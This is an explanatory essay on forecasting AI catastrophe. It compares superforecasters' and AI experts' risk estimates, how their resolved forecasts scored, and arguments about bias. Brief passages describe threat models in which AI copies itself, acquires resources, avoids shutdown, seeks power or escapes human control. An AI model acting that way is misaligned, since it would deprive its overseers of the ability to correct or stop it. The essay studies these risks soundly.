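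The superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than the experts, but their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they already knew. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Within both groups, the better scorers gave lower estimates of risk. The best-scoring fifth of the experts had a median of 3% for AI catastrophe by 2100, against 12% for all the AI experts. However, an expert whose own view was close to the superforecasters' could have predicted them well just by assuming that other people thought the same way.

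Several participants blamed the format for the two sides' failure to move closer. In comments on the institute's announcement, they recalled large, mostly anonymous teams, hastily written notes and feedback that took more than a week to arrive. One had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in detail. If they were right, a better-organised discussion should have narrowed the gap.

### Eight weeks of organised argument

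The institute tried one in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasons well. It also recruited 11 AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well, all of whom it expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's charitable funder, had recommended many of this second group. The organisers moderated a continuous online discussion and about 35 hour-long video calls between pairs of opponents.

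The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Humanity losing control of its future counted only if it led to one of these outcomes.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end | Median hours of work |
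|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% | 31 |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% | 80 |

The final medians differ by a factor of 167, far more than the factor of eight in the tournament, because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly. The gap therefore can't be used to estimate how far apart experts and superforecasters usually are. The result is useful for finding out what people disagree about once they have had time to explain themselves.

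The medians moved slightly closer, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the discussion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said that after the release of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, policymakers and the public had reacted to AI risk better than these participants had expected. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, and the group's mean fell even though its median rose.

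Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible explanations for the gap: the sides had not understood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer term, or disagreed about how the world works in general.

The evidence against misunderstanding as an explanation for the disagreement is moderately strong. At the end, each participant listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists mostly matched what the other side would have written. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said he saw no sign that people who hadn't converged after 50 to 100 hours would have done so after 1,000. Some participants did complain that the other group misunderstood them, and people can summarise an argument without appreciating why others find it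 persuasive. But the sceptics put in more than twice as many hours as their opponents, so it would be hard to attribute their views to unfamiliarity with the arguments.

One difference between the lists is relevant to the charge of bias. The sceptics were much more likely than the concerned group to name precaution, the idea that we should be very careful about extreme dangers even if they are unlikely, as one of the best arguments for worry. Precaution is about the costs of error, so it supports a low threshold for acting but not a high probability estimate. The concerned participants mostly defended their estimates with claims about the world, such as that alignment is technically hard and that competition makes companies careless. Those claims may be wrong, and people don't always know why they believe things. Still, on this evidence, the sceptics were more likely than the concerned group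 to explain that group's worry by the size of the stakes.

### What the two sides expected by 2030

The institute had hoped to find good cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's views on the larger disagreement. From about 250 ideas, the organisers selected 33 questions for quick forecasts and a few for longer study. They also considered suggestions from a separate project. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes that project, in which the institute interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters and generated 75 questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was by 2030 and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if that event happened.

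The best question for bringing the sides together was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, all without human help. On average, learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

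That 5% is an average over both possible answers, and one answer could change estimates much more. Karger said the sceptics gave the finding a probability of about 1%, and that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. A consistent forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. If the finding never came, the sceptics would therefore drop only from 0.1% to about 0.09%. By the same rule, someone who starts very low must consider a large increase unlikely, however open-minded they are. A person at 0.1% can expect at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 1%.

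Incidents with autonomous AI agents in 2026 have made a positive answer more likely, but they do not settle the question, because an evaluator must still conclude that models can do all three things.

The most informative questions for the concerned group were mostly about whether alignment research would succeed, though a long war between major powers would also have changed their estimates. The sceptics gave more weight to new lethal technologies and to demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Most measures of AI capabilities and near-term economic effects would not have changed either group's estimates much. The sceptics had not based their low estimates on slow progress before 2030, so rapid progress since 2023 doesn't by itself show that the concerned group was right.

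In both groups, one of the best predictors of whether someone changed their mind was whether their own peers did. This could be conformity. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants trusted their peers to change only for a good reason, but they can't distinguish the two explanations with their data.

### What they expected afterwards

Both groups thought that AI would probably surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median estimate was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, centuries after they expected AI to surpass human thinking. Some sceptics said that AI would also need physical abilities to do great harm, and that people would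 remain necessary for a long tail of tasks.

A survey at the end of the 2022 tournament supports the same conclusion. The median probability of extinction by AI by 2100 was 0.225% among superforecasters and 2% among AI experts, about nine times higher. When respondents assumed that AI able to replace all human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070, the medians rose to 1% and 6%, a ratio of six. Under the same assumption, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 3% and 7%, a ratio of just over two. Only about 23 experts answered, and their figures were lower when the milestone was explosive economic growth instead, so the exact ratios mean little. But the extra century reduced the ratio more than the shared assumption about when advanced AI would arrive.

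The two sides of the 2023 project nearly agreed about the risk over the next 1,000 years. The concerned group gave a median probability of 40% and the sceptics gave 30% for a set of bad outcomes that included extinction caused by AI, a halving of the population because of misaligned AI, and average human well-being falling below 4 out of 10. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, took this to mean that even the sceptics weren't confident that things would go well and just thought disaster would take longer.

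That is only part of the explanation, because the list of outcomes was also much broader. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100. Their estimate for existential catastrophe by that date was 0.12%, about 19 times lower. So either they expected the danger to grow greatly after 2100, or much of their 30% consisted of outcomes that humanity would survive. The near-agreement still suggests that superforecasters did not regard AI as harmless. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

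### The arguments behind the gap

The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the extinction of a widespread species within 80 years very unlikely. The concerned group started from what happened to other animals when a more intelligent species arrived. After humans reached most continents, many of the large mammals there died out. Both arguments take a base rate from past cases, but the groups disagreed about which cases resemble AI, and more data about mammals or economic growth cannot settle that.

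They also disagreed about how far to trust an argument with many steps. The sceptics thought that extinction would require many things to go wrong: someone has to build extremely capable AI, the AI has to have a harmful goal, people have to fail to control it, and it has to succeed in killing everyone. Multiplying the probabilities of these steps gives a small number. At least one concerned participant replied that survival also requires many things to go right. The result can depend on which outcome is assumed to require many steps. With five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, the probability of extinction is 3% if all five are necessary for extinction and 97% if all five are necessary for survival.

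A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary suggested that the concerned side relies on theory because it is predicting a break with history, while a sceptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened. Another reader thought this was probably right but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. The second reader added that if such an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is a strong sign that it is not good enough.

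How much weight the superforecasters' skepticism deserves depends on how well their skill extends to long-range questions about technology. In the forecasting competition where many of them showed that skill, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Forecasts made in the 2022 tournament for 2100 cover a period about 130 times as long. Forecasting technology may also require different knowledge from forecasting elections. On the tournament questions that have since been resolved, experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

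The difficulty of killing everyone explains a good part of the gap, but not most of it. Teams in the tournament pointed out that more than 5,000 people live in tribes with little or no outside contact, and that an AI would have no obvious reason to hunt them down. A concerned participant in the 2023 project thought an AI would not need a motive to kill, because almost any goal other than preserving human civilisation would lead it to reshape the world in ways that leave no place for humans. To see how much this mattered, the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. The ratio between the groups fell from 167 to 32, which removes about a third of the gap on a logarithmic scale, but the gap in percentage points grew.

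The other large disagreement was about how society would respond. Sceptics expected dangers to become visible while people could still deal with them, and thought that good but imperfect safeguards would achieve a lot. The concerned group expected companies and governments to race ahead because the rewards for having the best AI are so large. Some of the concerned group lowered their estimates, and the most common reason they gave was policymakers' reaction to GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown seemed more likely than before. These changes suggest that their alarm was not fixed in advance, although three such people are a very small sample.

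### The comparison in 2026

The institute plans to survey its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel every month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a group of 339 AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, which is a wider range of specialists than in 2022. The institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. The vast majority of the panel's early forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from individual experts' uncertainty about their own answers and the other half from disagreement between experts, so "the expert view" describes even this one panel only loosely.

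In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panel members repeated a forecast they had made about nine months earlier. They estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups shrank by about half.

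Superforecasters went from predicting later dates for AI milestones than the experts to predicting earlier ones. In 2022, they expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts expected it in 2030. By the spring of 2026, both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defined this as affordable AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If the panel does agree, the median superforecaster expected this to happen in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour programming tasks reliably by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

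The scale measures how large AI's effects will be, whether good or bad, so these results don't show that superforecasters had become more afraid. 70% of them thought AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 58% of experts. The results do rule out the simple explanation that superforecasters give low estimates of catastrophe because they don't believe AI will become powerful soon. Any remaining gap between these two groups' estimates must come from what they expect powerful AI to do and how they expect people to respond.

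The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June, again covered catastrophe, defined almost as it was in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

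| AI catastrophe by | Expert median if progress is slow | Expert median if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Getting a single figure requires weighting the two columns and allowing for speeds in between. The weights are hard to find. The best-known candidate is the 23% that *Introducing LEAP* gives for rapid progress, but this is the average forecast of the share of panel members who would eventually choose that scenario, not its probability. Whatever the weights, the experts' overall median for 2100 should lie between 2% and 10%, which is below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022. AI experts in general are unlikely to have become less worried during four years of rapid progress, so the lower figure is more likely due to the institute asking a different group of experts. That is a reason to doubt that either the 12% or the 3%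 represents AI experts as a whole.

The institute's summary of the ninth wave contains no superforecaster median for catastrophe, so the figure to compare is still the 2.13% from 2022. The institute did publish both groups' forecasts for a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this 70% and the median expert 62%. If experts generally leaned toward alarm, their median should have been higher here too. At least for this panel, a claim of bias would have to be limited to the very worst outcomes, where forecasters have the least evidence to correct them.

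### Why the gap cannot show who is biased

If the evidence available in 2022 supported a particular probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, that probability determines how much of the eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters is due to each group's error.

| If the evidence supported | The experts' 3% was | The superforecasters' 0.38% was |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 times too high | Nearly 4 times too high |
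| 0.38% | 8 times too high | Right |
| 1.07% | 2.8 times too high | 2.8 times too low |
| 3% | Right | 8 times too low |
| 10% | 3.3 times too low | 26 times too low |

The tournament results fit every row equally well. Even if the two groups had agreed, both could have been wrong. Seeing which side changes its mind in a discussion doesn't help either, since people can do so because they are open to evidence or because they are easily swayed. A third group's agreement with either side would add little if it had learned to forecast in the same way as the superforecasters it sided with, or had read the same books as the experts it sided with. We need evidence from outside the disagreement, such as the known outcomes of events that both sides made predictions about.

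Until then, someone who has to act can give each group some weight. Equal weights give an average of 1.7%. Weighting the superforecasters ten times as heavily as the experts gives 0.62%, still well above the superforecasters' own 0.38%. The average stays close to 0.38% only if that person is almost certain that the experts are wrong.

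## Scoring the forecasts that have come due

The 2022 tournament provides some of that outside evidence, because many of its questions concerned the next few years. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, so the Forecasting Research Institute could grade experts and superforecasters on the same events. The subjects included AI benchmarks, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and renewable energy.

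### How to grade a probability

The usual grade is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 20% chance of rain tomorrow. If she says 20%, she will score 0.64 if it rains and 0.04 if it stays dry, so she expects 0.16 on average (0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04). If she says 10% or 30%, she expects 0.17, and if she says 0%, she expects 0.20. She does best by saying what she believes, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. Some sensible-looking grades, such as the plain difference without squaring, lack this property. With that grade, saying 20% would give her 0.32 on average and saying 0% only 0.20, so she would do best to say 0% despite believing the chance is 20%.

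Someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. The forecasting website Metaculus scored 0.207 on yes-or-no AI questions, and when critics called this record "near chance", it objected that such a score is not like a coin flip. The score is better than chance but not outstanding. A well-calibrated forecaster who answered every question with either 71% or 29% would score about the same.

Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The difference between two people's logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them, so it directly measures how far the outcomes should shift someone deciding which of the two to trust. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score.

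### The 38 questions

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Both superforecasters and experts did much better than educated members of the public, who scored about as well as the bottom 3% of participants.

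The results on the tournament's short-run questions do not support preferring superforecasters' estimates of AI existential risk to domain experts'. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) had advised anyone who trusted such estimates to prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research had found that domain experts forecast worse than people trained in forecasting.

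Neither group's record justifies much deference. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and the algorithms are hard to beat on both. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. It may have beaten the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm.

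Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. These errors fit the idea that specialists expect rapid change from technology, good or bad, better than the idea that experts generally lean toward alarm. An alarmed forecaster would have expected clean technology to disappoint.

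### Four surprises about AI

Both groups had expected too little progress in AI. The institute published the probabilities each had given to the actual outcomes on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The last column shows the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
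|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| All four, if they were independent | 0.2% | 0.003% | 65 |

If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios and get about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. Someone who began by giving the two groups' views of AI progress even odds would then be 98% sure that the experts' view was the better one.

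But the outcomes were closely related, because rapid improvement in large language models lay behind all of them. A forecaster who failed to foresee that improvement would have got every question wrong. In the extreme case, AI could win Olympiad gold only if the other three things also happened. The probability of all four would then be the probability of the gold medal alone, 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters, and the ratio would be 3.7. The right figure lies somewhere between 3.7 and 65, probably nearer the lower end. It still favours the experts, although they too gave each outcome less than an even chance.

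This advantage concerns what AI can do, and no benchmark score tests whether people would lose control of a very capable AI or whether it would kill everyone. The superforecasters' own answers give a rough idea of how much their extinction forecasts depend on AI's capability. In the survey at the end of the tournament, their median for extinction rose about fourfold on the assumption that AI could replace all human labour by 2070. Applying the same factor to their 0.38% forecast would raise it to about 1.7%. That is a substantial correction, but the experts' median also tripled on that assumption, so the correction would close only a small part of the gap.

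Among individual forecasters, regardless of group, the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero. The most accurate did not consistently give low estimates of extinction, which would have been some reason to believe those estimates. Skill at predicting other people's answers, however, was associated with a particular view of the risk. A weak relationship between accuracy and risk estimates could have gone unnoticed, because 38 questions measure an individual's skill only roughly, and measurement noise pulls any correlation toward zero.

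More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave 1% and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 (99% against 91%). The superforecasters could therefore be right about several questions like this one without the evidence shifting much in their favour.

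### Later forecasts about AI

A survey by the website AI Digest tests more directly whether people who fear AI exaggerate what it will do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the 421 respondents' forecasts for the end of 2025. Most respondents had some experience in AI but were early in their careers. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters put the chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, above 10%.

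| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
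| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

If fear of extinction had distorted these people's judgment in general, most of the forecasts should have been too high. Only two were, those about software faults and public concern. The largest error about AI itself was on revenue, which grew almost fivefold in a year, while many respondents had expected it to double or triple. On Cybench, some respondents had not extended the trend, and others had thought companies would be reluctant to report scores that made their models look dangerous.

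The respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of its models' danger. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, which is slightly worse than saying 50% every time. Most of the error comes from the weapons question, the one serious miss, where the respondents underestimated the chance of a higher rating. Many had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to someone with only basic training. There are only three questions, and the ratings are a company's judgments about the danger of its own models rather than counts of people harmed.

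A much bigger surprise has since come in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, published in November 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000, and only one had been solved when the experts made their forecasts. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%.

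It happened within ten months. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 of its AI agents had resolved the problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents proved that a smoothly driven fluid can, in theory, develop a point where the flow becomes infinitely fast. They took 88 hours and built on a strategy that two Spanish mathematicians had developed over several years, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

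A second problem was solved on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical reasoning. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it a day later in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it, so this question has a clearer answer than most forecasting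 questions get.

An expert who had said 60% gets a Brier score of 0.16. Those above 81% score better than 0.04, and those below 30% score worse than 0.49. The early date is harder to reconcile with a 60% forecast than the event itself. If a solution is equally likely in every year that begins without one, a 60% chance over the 15 years to 2040 puts only about 5% in the first ten months. Experts who expected AI to keep improving would have put even less in those months. Here too, people with expert knowledge of AI underestimated it.

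Forecasters who do well on capabilities or elections aren't necessarily well calibrated about disasters. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the crowds had predicted, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the field still lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration on advanced AI.

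### Why rare events are so hard to score

More forecasts about AI progress will resolve over time, but too few about extinction will resolve to show whether the superforecasters or the experts were more accurate. Suppose AI has not wiped out humanity by 2100. The superforecasters gave that outcome a probability of 99.62% and the experts gave it 97%, so it would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.027. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 112 such results in a row, all independent and each covering a period as long and as risky as 2022 to 2100, and we will get only one. Extinction caused by AI would favour the experts by 7.9 to 1, but nobody would be alive to use that evidence.

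Forecasts of a lesser disaster are only somewhat easier to test. Experts gave AI catastrophe by 2100 a 12% chance and superforecasters gave it 2.13%, and it would take about 28 independent non-events to favor the lower figure by 20 to 1. Forecasts of smaller AI disasters will come due sooner and more often, but they will do little to show which group is more accurate because the two groups nearly agree about them.

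Scoring rules do not solve the problem, because they barely penalize exaggerating a tiny probability. If the true chance of an event is 0.01% and a forecaster says 1%, she has exaggerated it a hundredfold, but her expected Brier score gets worse by about 0.0001, the same as if she had said 51% when the true chance was 50%. The logarithmic rule is stricter, but it penalizes this exaggeration only about as much as saying 57% when the true chance is 50%.

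Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. G also knows the true probabilities but reports 1% whenever the true figure is lower. Each forecasts a different set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. G's habit affects only one event in a hundred, and even then it lowers G's score only slightly, so luck can easily hide the difference between them. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that for F to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead, each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule and a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that a systematic overestimate of rare risks is "empirically undetectable".

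That conclusion is too strong. The totals are enormous because F and G forecast different events, and one of them may get an easier set. If both answer the same questions, as people do in a tournament, most of that luck cancels out and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. Nearly all of those questions are still wasted, because they concern events above 1%, on which F and G agree. A tournament limited to events below 1% would need about 1,000 questions. About five of those events would happen, whereas G's forecasts imply ten, a detectable difference.

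An organiser could run a tournament like that with questions about rare accidents, rare weather and improbable political events. The thousand events would have to be independent, which the four AI questions were not. The results would show whether AI experts exaggerate small probabilities in general, or whether superforecasters understate them, but a tendency found with rare floods might not carry over to forecasts of extinction.

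### Whether the probabilities have any basis

Measuring forecasters' skill is only one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways, and that none of them works for extinction by AI.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of other drivers, and choosing a somewhat different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction by AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

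A second way is to calculate the probability from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids, although no one has observed an impact big enough to threaten humanity. They extrapolate how often large impacts occur from records of thousands of small ones. They then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how technology and governments will develop.

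The remaining basis for a forecast is personal judgment, which a forecaster can support only with a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record of predicting elections correctly would not make us believe the same person's unexplained forecast that aliens will land within a year. They also point out that the judgments vary widely. The middle half of the tournament's AI experts put the probability of extinction between 0.25% and 12%, a 48-fold range that is much wider than the gap between the experts' median and the superforecasters'. They therefore say governments should not base burdensome restrictions on such figures.

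They do think that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, because milestones happen often enough to show who predicts them well. Narayanan later co-wrote the expert panel's first paper. The scoring results since 2025 are consistent with their distinction between milestones and extinction, since the results provide some evidence of who understood AI progress but almost none about whose extinction estimate to believe.

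In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) answers that people who avoid probabilities still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus and earlier at the Forecasting Research Institute, notes that calling a risk "negligible" is also a claim about the future, and one that different readers will understand differently. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They use this to show that people read the same number in very different ways, and remark that 15% is about a thousand times higher than they would accept from a techno-optimist. But the example also supports Hickman, because without the number nobody would have noticed that Khan meant something so different by "techno-optimist".

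Numbers also let other people check whether someone's beliefs are consistent. Hickman imagines a person who puts extinction by AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack that uses AI to shut down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand implies a current estimate of at least one in 100,000, ten times the one given. Hickman does not mention the inconsistency, but it helps her argument, because a reader could not have found it if she had written "very unlikely" and "more concerned".

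Her other main argument is that estimates are useful when they change. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The crowd put the probability at 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. The crowd was responding sensibly to troop movements and diplomacy. The equivalent evidence for extinction is less clear, and participants in the 2023 project found few events before 2030 that would change their minds much.

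One of the essay's readers replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small, or that restricting AI development would probably increase it, as the essay asserts. The objection succeeds against anyone who infers that the 3% is too high from the fact that it has no sound basis. Narayanan and Kapoor do not quite infer this, since they say that even the superforecasters' figures may be vast overestimates but that we can't know. Another reader raised a difficulty that the essay had missed. An asteroid's path does not depend on what people do, so scientists can first work out the danger and then ask how much a defence would reduce it. AI risk has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them.

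Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upward. They say the logarithmic rule penalizes a near-zero forecast so severely if the event happens that a forecaster with only a rough range in mind does best to report the higher end of it. More exactly, they explain in a note, the rule rewards reporting the average of the range, which may be well above its middle. But the average is also the right figure to base a decision on, because the expected loss from doing nothing rises in proportion to the probability. Someone who finds 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally plausible should act on their average, 2.8%, even though three of the four values are lower. The weakness is that the average depends heavily on which values are included. Without the 10%, it is 0.37%. The two averages are very close to the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, and they differ only because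 one includes the 10%.

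## Looking for bias in who is asked and what they stand to lose

We can't yet tell from forecasting scores whether the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% is closer to the truth. A critic can still look for bias by asking how people came to be in each group and what they gain or lose by giving a high or low number. Such arguments are easy to invent because almost any motive can explain almost any opinion. To make a credible case, the critic has to explain how the bias would work, which way it would move the estimate, and what observation would distinguish it from an honest difference in judgment.

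### Worried people choose to study the risk

Suppose 1,000 students know equally little about AI risk, and 900 of them put the chance of extinction at 0.3% while the other 100 put it at 5%. If 1% of the first group and 20% of the second go on to study the subject, the field will consist of 9 people who say 0.3% and 20 who say 5%. The median "expert" estimate will then be 5%, nearly 17 times the typical student's, even though nobody has exaggerated or learned anything.

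One way to look for this effect is to ask people who worry about AI to estimate unrelated risks. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) did this with data from the 2022 tournament. Participants had estimated the probability that a natural cause, such as an asteroid or a supervolcano, would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The third of participants most concerned about AI said 0.14%, and the third least concerned said 0.01%. Studying AI doesn't teach people about asteroids, so Clancy suspects that general pessimism or optimism explains both answers. He calls this pattern correlated pessimism.

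The pattern is good evidence that something general influences people's estimates, but it doesn't show which group is wrong. An estimate of 0.14% by 2100 implies one such disaster about every 56,000 years, and 0.01% implies one every 780,000. Some geologists think the largest volcanic eruptions happen every few tens of thousands of years, and nobody knows how many people the resulting crop failures would kill today, so the higher estimate isn't obviously the biased one. Participants may also have had a reason to link the two risks, because someone who thinks modern society would collapse under a severe shock should give higher figures for both volcanoes and AI.

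Clancy thinks the domain experts are more likely than the superforecasters to be biased. He argues that people who are too pessimistic about catastrophes have an obvious reason to become experts on them, but he sees no reason why people who are too optimistic would enter forecasting tournaments and do well. He adds that superforecasters find out when their optimism was wrong, while experts often get no such correction.

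Tournaments can, however, favour optimists. Suppose a tournament includes 50 questions about disasters, each with a true probability of 1%. There is a 61% chance that none of the disasters happens, and in that case a forecaster who said 0.1% every time will outscore one who correctly said 1%. The advantage is tiny, so this selection is probably weak. The correction that Clancy relies on is also weak, because scoring rules hardly penalise errors about very rare events.

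A better test is to compare experts' warnings about their own subject with what happened. Clancy describes a 2014 report in which futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chances that various groups would carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their ranges add up to 2.75 expected attacks, and apparently only one occurred. This is consistent with too much alarm, but if 2.75 had been the right expectation, there would still have been about a 24% chance of one attack or none. The low ends of the ranges add up to 1.23, which is closer to the outcome.

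### Mission and shared circles

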